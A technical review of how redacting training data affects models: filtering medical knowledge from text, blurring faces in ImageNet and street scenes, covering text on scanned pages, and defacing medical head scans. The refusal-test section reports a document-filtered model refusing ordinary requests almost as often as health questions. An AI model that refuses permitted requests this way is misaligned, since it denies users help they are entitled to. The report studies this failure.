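Replacement did better than deleting headers on leaks and on other Enron emails. Joshi and colleagues conclude that replacement offers the better trade-off when the model will work on text like its training data, but acknowledge that deleting headers did better on other kinds of text. One would expect this pattern from the two methods. The test emails have headers, and a model that has seen fewer headers will predict them less well, even if it predicts the messages themselves just as well. Measuring perplexity on the bodies alone would have shown whether deletion also made the model worse at predicting the messages.

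The difference in leaks, roughly 12 addresses versus 21, is also small, and it comes from a single training run with each method. Both methods deliberately left one real copy of each address in the data. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments on encyclopedia text, a model produced addresses it had seen in only one passage, so an address that appears once can still leak. A curator who wants to protect every person in the emails has to replace the first occurrence too.

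### Removing medicine on purpose

Rathi and Radford made the most detailed comparison while looking for a way to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, out of language models. Their models were too small to learn such things, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve everything else.

They call medicine the forget domain and the remaining subjects the retain domain. For the forget domain, they tested how well a model predicts medical research papers, where worse predictions meant a more successful filter. For the retain domain, they used papers on biology and on unrelated subjects such as physics and philosophy. Biology is the most revealing test because it is so close to medicine that a crude filter will also remove much of it.

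The team trained one classifier to mark single tokens as medical and another to mark whole documents. They then trained models from scratch on a collection of educational web pages, using four versions of the text:

- the original;
- without the documents that the classifier marked as medical;
- with all documents present, but with loss masking on the medical tokens;
- with the special "hidden" token in place of each medical one.

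The classifiers removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, depending on their settings. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering.

Much of this comes from how medical words are spread across the web pages. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and most of the others contained a few. The document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Dropping those documents therefore discarded a lot of ordinary text and left the medical sentences in the other documents.

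### What the slowdown figures mean

Rathi and Radford express the loss of medical ability as a compute slowdown. Suppose that a model trained on filtered text with an amount of computation $C_f$ reaches a certain loss on medical papers. They use a series of unfiltered models of different sizes to estimate the computation $C_b$ that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

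$$\frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for the hidden token. The hidden-token model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Slowdowns grew with model size because unfiltered models improve quickly on medical text as they get larger, while filtered ones improve slowly.

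Slowdown is based on how well a model predicts text, which loss masking directly affects, so the team also tested the models with questions. All the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions.

The methods differed more on open questions. Another language model graded the answers, and the token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Document filtering reduced accuracy less. Asked how adults get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, the document-filtered model named contaminated food but gave the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The word "botulism" had appeared in its training input, but it was never trained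 to predict the medical tokens around the word.

The team then tested how easily fine-tuning on medical papers could restore the knowledge. To match an unfiltered model, the model trained with the hidden token needed about nine times as much text as the document-filtered one, and the model trained with loss masking needed about twice as much.

### The refusal test

A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a model still wants it to recognize a dangerous question and decline to answer. Earlier work on offensive language had suggested that filtering makes this harder, since a model that has rarely seen a kind of text is worse at recognizing it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested both behaviors on questions the models had not seen.

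The model trained with the hidden token refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had learned to refuse without learning when to do so.

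The size of that failure depended on how the team trained the refusals. When they taught the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and was only slightly worse than the unfiltered model at refusing health questions. The hidden token's advantage appeared in both versions of the test.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model can distinguish text it has learned to predict from text it has not, and that this is enough for refusing. It is not enough for finer distinctions. In a test of the smallest models' internal representations, those trained with token filtering were much worse than the others at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers.

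### Reading the result in reverse

A privacy team has the opposite aim. It wants a model that does not know particular facts about particular people but can still handle names, dates and medical histories. Rathi and Radford wanted the model to lose ability, so a high slowdown was a success for them, but it would worry a privacy team.

The smaller loss on neighbouring subjects also applies to redacting identifiers, because removing unwanted tokens scattered through useful documents preserves more of the rest than removing the documents. The advantage should be larger for identifiers, which made up only about 3% of the words in the Swedish notes, while about half of the text in the dropped medical documents was medical. A privacy rule is also stricter than their document classifier, which judged each document as a whole. Dropping every document with at least one sensitive token would have removed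 77% of their web pages.

The 7,000-fold slowdown shows how much redaction can weaken a model on the redacted material itself. A curator who replaces every date with the same token and trains a model from scratch on the result should expect it to be very bad with dates. Document filtering did less harm in this respect only because it left medical words in the remaining documents. Dropping every document that contains a date would also leave the model no dates to learn from.

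Two further experiments by Rathi and Radford suggest why the damage is often smaller in practice. In one, they randomly reversed some of the classifier's labels, and even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Models evidently learn a lot from the few examples a filter misses. A model can therefore keep its general ability with dates even if the detector finds most of them, but every date the detector misses could leak. The detector in the 2022 Swedish experiment missed nearly half of the full dates.

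In the other experiment, they began filtering only after 40% of training, and the filter was about ten times less effective. The Swedish models had similarly learned ordinary Swedish, including names and dates, before they saw any hospital records. Redacting only the fine-tuning data is therefore less likely to destroy a general ability than redacting the entire pretraining corpus. The model can still learn new habits from the redacted text, such as writing placeholders.

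Loss masking may preserve a model's ability to recognize sensitive material. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with the loss masked on offensive text. The models still had to interpret the offensive words to predict the harmless ones that followed. They became better at recognizing toxic content, and their answers did not become more toxic.

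If the same holds for identifiers, loss masking could have kept the Swedish model trained without the flagged sentences from getting worse at finding identifiers, which happened because it had seen too few of them. Loss masking would also have kept the 19% of the text that sentence removal deleted, though with the real names still in it.

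## Blurring and covering parts of photographs and scanned documents

The sensitive area of an image may also contain part of an object the model should learn to recognize. A box over a musician's face, for example, can also cover a harmonica. The damage therefore depends on what else is in the area, as well as on whether the area is blurred or covered.

### What each operation removes and adds

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with a width σ that sets how far the averaging reaches. The blur removes fine detail, such as the shape of the eyes, but keeps the skin tone, the lighting and the position of the head. The same σ hides a small face much better than a large one. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) tested whether a face-recognition system could match blurred faces to the original photographs.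 With σ at 4% of the width of the face crop, the system matched 50% of the faces in one set of driving images and 57% in another. A fixed σ of 7 pixels would blur any crop more than 175 pixels wide even less, relative to its size.

A solid overlay, the image version of a mask, removes everything in the area and leaves a flat patch with a sharp edge. Pixelation divides the area into blocks and gives each block its average colour. Synthetic replacement, the image version of a surrogate, uses a generative model to paint an invented face or body. It leaves no flat patch, but it can add false details, such as a head that faces the wrong way.

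All of these operations leave information outside the altered area intact. When Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher (2026) covered the faces in a set of celebrity portraits for *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval*, a classifier still identified the person's gender correctly 85.5% of the time, presumably from hair and clothing. Replacing the whole body hides more but can still leave clues. *ReGenHuman* (2026) describes a system that regenerates people in video from their poses. Because the system copies each pose exactly, it preserves the way a person walks.

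### Faces in ImageNet

The most widely used part of ImageNet has 1.43 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Only three categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people appear in many others, sitting on chairs or walking dogs. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) ran a commercial face detector on all the images, then paid crowd workers to correct its boxes, partly because automatic face analysis works less well for some races and genders. In 20 categories they chose as difficult, the detector missed an average of 2.15 faces per 50 images, and 0.95 were still missing after the correction. They found 562,626 faces in total, in 243,198 images (17% of the photographs).

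The team then trained 15 kinds of neural network on three versions of the images: the originals, one with blurred faces, and one with a grey box over each face. They trained each network three times on each version and tested it on images altered in the same way. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Top-1 accuracy is how often the model's first guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is how often the right category is among its five best guesses.

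| Images | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0 | 89.1 |
| Blurred faces | 69.4 | 88.6 |
| Covered faces | 69.1 | 88.4 |

With covered faces, four of the 15 networks lost 1.1 or 1.2 points of top-1 accuracy, more than the 1% maximum that Yang and colleagues describe. That maximum holds for top-5 accuracy.

The loss was much larger for objects that people wear or hold near their faces.

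| Category | Share of the object that faces cover | Loss of top-5 accuracy with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica | 29.1% | 8.9 points |
| Mask | 24.8% | 8.7 points |
| Snorkel | 30.5% | 6.0 points |

Losses were also larger in categories with more of their image area blurred. Categories with less than 1% blurred lost an average of 0.3 points, and those with at least 8% blurred lost 4.0.

A small average can hide such losses because each category counts for only a thousandth of it. Suppose that blurring costs 20 categories 9 points each and the other 980 only 0.25 points each. The average loss is

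$$\frac{20\times 9+980\times 0.25}{1000}\approx 0.43 \text{ points},$$

which is about what Yang and colleagues measured for top-5 accuracy. Even if a model lost the ability to recognize harmonicas completely, the average would fall by less than 0.1 points, about as much as it varies between repeated training runs.

Results for single categories can also be misleading. When faces were blurred, top-1 accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.0% for Eskimo dogs and rose from 46.3% to 63.2% for Siberian huskies, although few of these photographs contain a human face. The two breeds look so alike that a model more or less has to pick one, and the models trained on blurred images predicted husky more often. Top-5 accuracy barely changed for either breed. A curator who sees a large change in one category should therefore check whether a similar-looking category changed in the opposite direction.

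### Reusing the models for other tasks

Developers often train a model on ImageNet, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset. Yang and colleagues tested this on four tasks. The table shows accuracy for the first two tasks and mean average precision for the others, all in percent. Mean average precision is higher when a model finds the right items without false alarms. The first three rows are for the network ResNet18, and the last is for an object detector built on a larger version of it.

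| Task | No ImageNet training | Original images | Blurred faces | Covered faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in small pictures | 92.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Recognizing scenes, such as a bedroom | 36.9 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Recognizing facial features, such as a smile | 45.1 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Finding objects in photographs | Not tested | 79.4 | 79.3 | 79.4 |

The detector found people just as well after training on altered faces. Yang and colleagues conclude that what the models learned transfers equally well, even to the task about faces, but the evidence for that task is mixed. Two of the eight networks tested on it, AlexNet and ShuffleNet, scored 4.8 and 3.1 points lower after training on blurred faces than after training on the original images, while the other six did at least as well. The results were also noisy, since one network did worse after training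 on the original images than with no ImageNet training. The models probably learned general visual features from ImageNet and learned about faces later, from the 5,000 unaltered portraits used for fine-tuning.

The main ImageNet experiment does not show how a model trained on blurred faces handles ordinary photographs, because the test images were blurred too. *Privacy Blur* (2025) tested this on a much larger scale by altering the faces in a collection of 2.1 billion captioned images, training a model on it from scratch, and measuring how well the model classified unaltered pictures in four other datasets. Pixelating the faces worked as well as Gaussian blurring or better.

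### People in street scenes

Blurring faces affects a model more when its task is to find people. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) altered people's faces or whole bodies in Cityscapes and BDD100K, which contain street scenes for self-driving cars, and in COCO, which contains everyday photographs. They blurred the faces or bodies with a σ of 7 pixels, covered them in grey, or replaced them with synthetic ones from a generative model. They then trained models on the altered images and tested them on the originals.

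The table shows average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. For the street scenes, the model had to outline each person, and for COCO it had to locate body points such as eyes and knees.

| Training images | People in Cityscapes | People in BDD100K | Body points in COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 | 65.2 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 | 53.5 |
| Faces covered | 34.9 | 31.4 | 52.0 |
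| Faces synthetic | 35.0 | 31.6 | 60.6 |
| Bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Bodies covered | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Bodies synthetic | 20.3 | 12.8 | 15.6 |

Altering faces made little difference in the street scenes, where most people are small or facing away. A face detector found a face for only 25% of the people in Cityscapes and 7% of those in BDD100K, compared with 64% in COCO. *R-LiViT* (2025) trained two versions of each of three object detectors, one on original roadside camera images and one on anonymized ones. The two versions found people and vehicles about equally well in original images.

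Altering faces in COCO made the model worse at finding whole people, as well as eyes and noses. Hukkelås and Lindseth suggest that the model had learned to treat the blurred or grey patch as a sign of a human body. When the whole body is grey, a model learns that people are grey shapes and then fails to find people in unaltered images. This is the most extreme form of the mismatch between redacted training data and unredacted use.

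Altering people in an image can also distort nearby objects. When Hukkelås and Lindseth retrained a model to find only other things, altering the bodies did not affect the scores for cars, buses or trucks but lowered those for bicycles and their riders. *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (2025) reports a similar loss for bicycles and motorcycles, which people often partly hide.

Models trained on images with synthetic people did much better than those trained on blurred or covered people, but far worse than those trained on real people. Hukkelås and Lindseth attribute the gap between synthetic and real people to unrealistic bodies, errors in estimating each person's pose, and lighting and colours that did not fit the scene. Adjusting the colours raised the score on Cityscapes from 20.3 to 21.5. In COCO, the eyes and noses of the synthetic faces probably did not match the positions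 marked in the training data.

Buettner and colleagues address this last problem by estimating which way each head faces and guiding the generator with that estimate. They ran an existing model for finding body points on their original driving images and on the altered ones. Agreement between the two sets of predictions was 54.1 with blurred heads and 79.6 with synthetic ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The team trained no model on the altered images, so these figures show how much information the images keep but not how well a model would learn from them. The method is also slow, taking about 3 seconds per frame to find and blur the sensitive areas and another 4 to generate the heads. At that rate, a million frames would take one graphics processor 81 days.

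### Redacted pages and the dispute over area

Researchers disagree about whether redaction harms scanned documents as training data. Most of the evidence comes from RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés. The pages became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach (2026) report in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that 15,956 pages (4%) contain sensitive personal data, including 2,342 social security numbers. Annotators marked the sensitive data by hand because one of the four commercial and open-source detectors Larson and Leach tried missed about 30% of the pages with a social security number.

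Larson and Leach replaced each marked item with an invented one of the same type, matching the font, size, slant and scanning noise of the original. To check for damage, they made three altered versions of each of 445 résumés, with black boxes, white boxes and synthetic replacements, and ran all the versions through a classifier already trained on the original pages. None of its predictions changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, its confidence shifted by an average of 0.0036 with black boxes, 0.0022 with white boxes and 0.0024 with replacements. The largest drop was about 0.30, on a page with only 3% of its area altered. The same test, with the same results, had already appeared in *De-Identification of Sensitive Personal Data in Datasets Derived from IIT-CDIP* (Larson, Lima and colleagues, 2024).

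*Analyzing the Impact of Redaction on Document Classification Performance*, a 2024 study by Pagel and colleagues, found that black boxes on RVL-CDIP pages reduced classification accuracy. A model trained on original pages was 2.56 percentage points less accurate on redacted ones, and a model trained on redacted pages was 2.08 points less accurate on original ones.

Larson and Leach attribute the disagreement to the area covered. Their boxes covered only the items that annotators had marked, less than 2% of most affected pages, and they suggest that the earlier study covered larger or less targeted areas. The earlier study's results partly support this. For the model trained on redacted pages, the correlation between the redacted share of a document category and its loss of accuracy was 0.87, so area accounts for about three quarters of the variation between categories. For the model trained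 on original pages, the correlation was only 0.31, so area accounts for about a tenth. The second condition, where area explains less, is the only one that both studies tested.

The effect of covering part of a page also depends on what is covered. Most RVL-CDIP pages carry a short identification code from the lawsuits, and a classifier using only these codes can identify the category of 69% of the pages. When Larson and Leach removed the codes, a leading model lost 11 points of accuracy. Covering one of these small codes can therefore reduce accuracy far more than covering a date of birth.

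Larson and Leach's résumé test is also narrow. None of the classifier's predictions changed across 445 pages, so the true rate of changed predictions on similar pages is probably below 0.7%. This is good evidence that small boxes rarely change predictions on résumés, but résumés are only one of 16 categories. The classifier had also trained on original pages, so the test does not show how training on redacted pages affects a model. The rest of their audit does not show this either, because they ran it on the replaced pages.

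Chen and colleagues varied the share of text boxes they altered on RVL-CDIP pages from 25% to 100%, and classified each page by comparing it with the most similar ones. The table gives accuracy on altered pages, in percent.

| Operation | Trained on originals, 25% altered | Trained on originals, 100% altered | Trained on altered pages, 25% altered | Trained on altered pages, 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
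| Blur | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 52.5 |
| Pixelation | 64.7 | 55.2 | 65.5 | 54.4 |
| Solid overlay | 62.7 | 58.3 | 57.7 | 61.9 |

Covering more text usually lowered accuracy, but the model trained on solid overlays did better when they covered all the text. Chen and colleagues suggest that partial redaction makes pages inconsistent, while covering every text box keeps the layout visible. Their models relied mostly on the white space around the text. Similarly, Pagel and colleagues found that the accuracy of the model trained on redacted pages fell more in categories where the redacted area varied more from page to page. A curator who has to cover a lot of text should therefore cover it consistently.

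Blurring harmed searches for similar documents more than it harmed classification. Chen and colleagues measured how closely search results on blurred pages matched those on the originals. As the share of text boxes blurred rose from 25% to 100%, the score fell from 85.4 to 50.5 out of 100, while the same model's classification accuracy did not change.

### What dropping the images would remove

Yang and colleagues, Hukkelås and Lindseth, Chen and colleagues, and Larson and Leach all altered images and kept them. None of them trained a model after dropping the images with sensitive content. Chen and colleagues dropped a few images, but only those where their software found no face or text to hide.

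By their counts, dropping every ImageNet photograph with a face would discard 17% of the images overall, but 97.5% of the bridegroom images, 59% of the clothing images and 48% of the musical instrument images. It would discard under 2% of the bird images. 106 categories would lose more than half of their images. Most of the remaining harmonica photographs would show one that nobody was playing, so a model might struggle to recognize a harmonica at a musician's mouth.

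Dropping the sensitive RVL-CDIP pages would remove only 4% of the dataset, but 43.6% of the résumés in an earlier sample included a date of birth. The résumé category also contains business cards and short biographies of executives, which are less likely to include one, so they would probably make up a larger share of the category after the sensitive pages were dropped.

Dropping every image with a person in it would leave a pedestrian detector with no examples of pedestrians. Replacing the people in Cityscapes with synthetic ones preserved 58% of the original score.

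## De-identifying medical images

Hospitals store most medical images in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a format that combines the pixels with a header of labelled fields. The header, text printed into the picture, and the anatomy can all identify a patient. Anatomy can do so because software can rebuild a recognizable face from a head scan. Removing identifiers from the header rarely affects an image model, but removing the face from a scan can seriously harm the model's performance.

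### The file header

The header of a DICOM image file may hold the patient's name, birth date and address, along with the hospital, the scanner and the scan date. The DICOM standard assigns each sensitive field an action code. *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (2025) lists the codes, which are instructions to delete a field, blank it, fill it with a dummy value, rewrite it without identifying details, or keep it.

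One code covers the long identification numbers that link the images of one scan. Software must replace each number with the same new number everywhere it appears. If it generated a different number for every file, the curator could no longer tell which images belong together, and might put some of a patient's images in the training set and others in the test set. The model would then score well partly because it had already seen that patient.

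Fixed rules clean headers well. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025) describes their use in MIDI-B, a challenge in which teams de-identified the same set of images. The rules removed every patient, staff and hospital name and missed about 1% of the protected health information, nearly all of it in addresses. Adding machine learning caught more of this information but also deleted a lot of harmless text from other fields. Losing that text matters mainly when the curator takes labels or model inputs, such as the patient's age, from the header.

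### Text printed in the image

The basic cleaning profile in DICOM (2022) does not cover an image's pixels. A curator who applied only this profile would remove "WEBER, ANNA" from the header of the invented chest film but leave it in the corner of the image.

The Clean Pixel Data Option in DICOM (2026) requires software to remove printed text by blacking out the stored pixel values. Covering the text with a separate graphic is not enough, because the program that opens the file may ignore the graphic. Training code often reads the pixel values directly, so a covered name would remain in the training data.

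The curator can remove all the text printed on an image or only the text that identifies someone. DICOM accepts removing all of it, since it can be hard to decide which text is identifying, but this also removes useful marks, such as notes that staff drew on the image. Another useful mark is the "L" or "R" on a chest film, which shows the side of the body. A few people have mirror-reversed organs, with the heart on the right, and without the letter their films look like flipped ordinary films.

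Removing only the identifying text requires software that can read it. *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* (2025) describes a program that saves the sensitive values from the header and reads all the text in the picture. It then overwrites the pixels in the box around any text that is more than 49% similar to a saved value. The low threshold allows for reading errors, such as "WEBFR" for "WEBER", but raises the risk of deleting harmless words. The program cannot recognize a name that is missing from the header, so the curator must run it before cleaning the header.

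Four MIDI-B teams removed printed text well, according to *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025), but the test set contained too few images with such text to support a firm conclusion. In one example, the software left part of the identifying text in place and put white blocks elsewhere. In another, it altered the anatomy shown in the image.

The challenge scored the removal of text, not its effect on a trained model. The closest evidence is the résumé test by Larson and Leach, in which small boxes changed none of a classifier's predictions. Ultrasound machines usually print the patient's details in a border outside the picture of the body, so blanking the border should do little harm. On an X-ray, the text can lie over the body. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) describes a system that finds the text and paints in plausible anatomy instead of a box. This avoids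 leaving a mark that a model could learn to treat as a sign of disease, but the painted tissue is a guess and could hide a real abnormality under the text.

Dropping every image with printed text would change the mix of image types in a collection. It would remove most ultrasound images, which routinely carry such text, and keep nearly all computed tomography (CT) scans, which normally do not. Among X-rays, it would mainly remove older ones, since printed identifiers are more common on digitized film.

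### Faces in head scans

CT and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) record the head as a three-dimensional grid of small cells called voxels. Software can draw the face by finding the boundary between skin and air. In *Impact of defacing on automated brain atrophy estimation*, Rubbert, Wolf and colleagues (2022) cite studies in which face-recognition software matched MRI scans to photographs of the same people in 83% of cases in 2019 and 97% in 2021.

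These experiments started with a photograph of a known person and searched a small set of scans for a match. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* notes that this is much easier than starting with an unknown scan and searching the whole world for its owner. Gao, Landman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reproducibility evaluation of the effects of MRI defacing on brain segmentation* that the small sets always contained the right person. The risk for a large public dataset is therefore lower than 97%, but somebody who knows that a colleague took part in a study could run this kind of search.

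DICOM also has an option for this problem, which requires removing or distorting enough of the pixels to prevent recognition. The standard warns that the result may be useless for the original purpose and gives dental images as an example.

### How defacing tools work

Defacing tools remove the face, obscure it, or replace it:

- QuickShear computes a flat plane between the brain and the face and sets every voxel on the facial side to zero.
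- PyDeface, MRI_Deface and FSL_deface align a standard head with the patient's and use a ready-made mask to remove the face. FSL_deface also removes the ears.
- Face_Masking, also called mask_face, blurs the surface until the face resembles a cubist portrait. Rubbert and colleagues excluded it from their study because a neural network had already reversed it.
- DeIdentifier, a commercial product, adds a randomized layer over the face and leaves the deeper anatomy alone.
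- mri_reface stretches an average face to fit the patient's head, puts it in place of the real one, and adjusts its brightness to match the rest of the scan.

Newer projects train their own detectors. *The RSNA Intracranial Aneurysm (RSNA-ICA) Dataset* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the scans of 425 people to outline faces and ears for a public set of brain aneurysm scans.

Gao, Landman and colleagues ran eight tools on 200 MRI scans and checked each result by eye. The table counts the failures.

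| Tool | Face left untouched | Part of the brain removed |
|---|---|---|
| QuickShear | 0 | 102 |
| FSL_deface | 0 | 37 |
| MRI_Deface | 7 | 36 |
| Defacer (a neural network) | 16 | 0 |
| Face_Masking | 0 | 3 |
| PyDeface | 0 | 0 |
| AnonyMI (blends in a generic face) | 0 | 0 |
| mri_reface | 0 | 0 |

Most of QuickShear's failures came from the separate program that located the brain. Failure counts also vary between datasets. In *Balancing privacy and performance*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) checked 600 MRI and CT scans and found that PyDeface left the face recognizable in 5–10% of them. mri_reface again had no failures.

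Face-recognition software may still identify a defaced scan that people cannot. In *Multisite Comparison of MRI Defacing Software Across Multiple Cohorts*, nine people matched 65% of the original faces to the right photographs, but only 4–14% after defacing. In an experiment that Gao, Landman and colleagues cite, face-recognition software still matched 28% of scans after FSL_deface, 30% after mri_reface and 38% after PyDeface.

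Defacing tools that remove more tissue generally hide the face better. In *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on scans from 185 cancer patients. The recognition score is the probability that recognition software rates a defaced scan as more similar to the same patient's original scan than to another patient's, so 0.5 is chance level.

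| Tool | Recognition score | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|
| QuickShear | 0.61–0.74 | Up to 87% for the mouth cavity and 62% for the jaw |
| DeIdentifier | 0.59–0.80 | Almost none |
| mri_reface | 0.70–0.91 | 5% for the eyes, 9% for the lenses |
| biometric_mask (cuts away part of the face) | 0.76–0.94 | 69% for the mouth cavity, 39% for the jaw |

The test compared scans with other scans, which is easier than matching them to photographs, so the scores probably overstate the risk. A tool can also preserve an organ's volume but change its contents. DeIdentifier raised the average brightness inside the eyes by about 25%, and mri_reface by 55%, so a model trained to find eyes on these scans would learn partly from invented tissue.

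### Training and testing on defaced neck scans

To plan radiotherapy, doctors outline the organs that radiation could harm, and developers train models to do this. In *Segmentation stability of human head and neck cancer medical images*, Sahlsten, Wahid and colleagues (2023) tested how defacing affects such models. They used MRI scans of 55 patients, with expert outlines of eight structures: the left and right salivary glands under the jaw and in front of the ears, and two groups of lymph nodes on each side of the neck.

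The team tried eight tools, and five of them failed on every patient. The tools are designed for scans of the whole brain, but these scans mostly showed the mouth and neck. The other three left the face in place in 18–29% of scans. The team built its models with the 29 patients on whom all three worked, using about 17 for each training run and the others for tuning and testing.

They scored the models with the Dice coefficient, which measures how far the model's outline overlaps the expert's:

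$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of voxels inside both outlines, $FP$ the number inside only the model's, and $FN$ the number inside only the expert's. If each outline contains 100 voxels and they share 76, the score is 0.76. A perfect match scores 1.

| Training scans | Tested on originals | Tested on mask_face | Tested on FSL_deface | Tested on PyDeface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
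| Original | 0.760 | 0.673 | 0.693 | 0.406 |
| mask_face | 0.742 | 0.733 | 0.668 | 0.413 |
| FSL_deface | 0.736 | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.465 |
| PyDeface | 0.449 | 0.417 | 0.395 | 0.653 |

The column for originals matters most to a hospital that trains on a public, defaced dataset and uses the model on its own patients. With mask_face or FSL_deface, the model's score fell by only about 0.02. With PyDeface, it fell by 0.31, mainly because the tool cut away structures that the model had to learn. PyDeface completely removed the lower group of neck lymph nodes in about 80% of the 55 patients, and the model trained on the cut scans never marked these nodes. They make up a quarter of the structures in the test. If each of them scored zero, the other structures averaged about 0.60, so the model also did worse on those.

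The top row applies to anyone who tests a model trained on ordinary scans against a public, defaced dataset. The score fell by 0.07 to 0.09 even with the two milder tools, so such a test would make a good model look worse than it is. The loss was three to five times as large as when a model trained on defaced scans was tested on originals. An original scan probably contains nearly everything that a model learns from defaced scans, but a defaced scan lacks tissue that a model trained on originals relies on and has sharp edges or blurred skin that were absent from its training data.

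A model trained on scans altered by mask_face scored 0.733 on scans altered the same way but only 0.668 on scans altered by another tool, FSL_deface. A curator who pools public datasets should therefore find out which tool each one used.

The last column can't be compared with the others, because it covers only the 169 structures, out of 232, that remained after PyDeface. The differences of 0.02 were statistically significant, but they come from 29 patients. On a separate set of 224 CT scans, no tool produced usable images. PyDeface removed the face from 46% of them but kept only the brain.

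### Organs far from the face

A study of CT scans found much less damage. In *Evaluating the impact of different deface algorithms on deep learning segmentation software*, Ammar, Zhu and colleagues (2025) defaced scans of 50 patients with DeIdentifier and mri_reface, then ran two commercial segmentation programs, INTContour and AccuContour, on the original and defaced versions. The Dice score in this study compares a program's outlines on the original and defaced scans, so it measures consistency, not accuracy.

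Deep structures such as the brainstem and spinal cord mostly scored above 0.9. For INTContour, the mouth cavity scored 0.91 after DeIdentifier and 0.79 after mri_reface, and the optic nerve scored 0.85 and 0.72, respectively. mri_reface altered tissue to an average depth of 75 mm, compared with 45 mm for DeIdentifier. It also changed the value of the air in front of the face from −1000 to −1090 on the CT scale, which is lower than air can be.

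A few outlines moved a lot, including two salivary gland outlines whose edges shifted by about 10 mm, but the planned radiation dose changed very little for most structures. One co-author co-founded the company behind DeIdentifier, which shares the Carina brand with INTContour, though DeIdentifier also did better on simple measurements such as depth. The programs were finished products, so the study does not show how training on defaced scans affects a model.

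Wang, Dai and colleagues found larger effects inside the brain. They used two programs to outline the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces at its centre, in scans of 200 patients. One program's Dice score against a neurologist's outlines fell from 0.98 on the original scans to 0.95 after mri_reface, 0.91 after PyDeface and 0.90 after QuickShear. Such programs first align and rescale the whole head, so removing the face can change results far from it.

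Three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also judged brain tumour scans from selected slices. When software chose the slices, their accuracy was 38.8% on the original scans and 28.4% on scans defaced with QuickShear. When radiologists chose them, the figures were 55.9% and 50.3%. Part of the first drop therefore came from the software picking worse slices from the defaced scans.

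Finally, Wang, Dai and colleagues tested a model that writes reports on emergency head CT scans. They conclude that mri_reface kept results within 3–5% of the originals. Scores for word overlap with real reports fell only slightly, for example from 0.12 to 0.11. But three doctors who rated the reports without knowing which scans they came from gave an average of 4.75 out of 6 to reports from the original scans and 2.35 to those from scans altered by mri_reface. The other two tools scored 2.13 and 2.16. The doctors' ratings are a better guide to whether a report is usable, and by that measure all three kinds of defacing seem to have done serious harm.

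### Rescanning as a yardstick

Two scans of the same person on the same day never match exactly, so researchers can judge the effect of defacing by comparing it with this ordinary variation. Gao, Landman and colleagues used two scans each from 21 healthy people. The Dice scores below measure how closely brain maps made from the first, unaltered scan match maps made from its defaced version or from the second scan.

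| Program | Defaced version | Second scan |
|---|---|---|
| SLANT (neural networks) | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| FreeSurfer (mostly older methods) | 0.918 | 0.879 |

Defacing changed the maps less than rescanning did. The comparison leaves out scans on which defacing failed, and part of the difference between the first scan and the rescan comes from the software that aligned them. In a larger set, FreeSurfer left almost an entire half of the brain unlabelled on two scans after Face_Masking, although Face_Masking had not touched any brain tissue.

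Rubbert and colleagues tested six de-identification tools on scans of 268 patients with Alzheimer's disease. They used software that compares each point of a patient's brain with healthy people of the same age and sex to show where tissue has shrunk. The results from two scans in the same session differed by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, while PyDeface, one of the six tools, changed the results by only 0.07 to 0.08.

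A defaced scan counted as an outlier if it differed from the original by more than 0.33, a limit that a quarter of ordinary repeat scans also exceeded. No tool produced outliers in more than 18% of scans, so on this measure defacing was no worse than rescanning. But one scan differed from its original by 2.23 after mri_reface, with no visible fault in the image, while the largest difference between two ordinary scans was 0.58.

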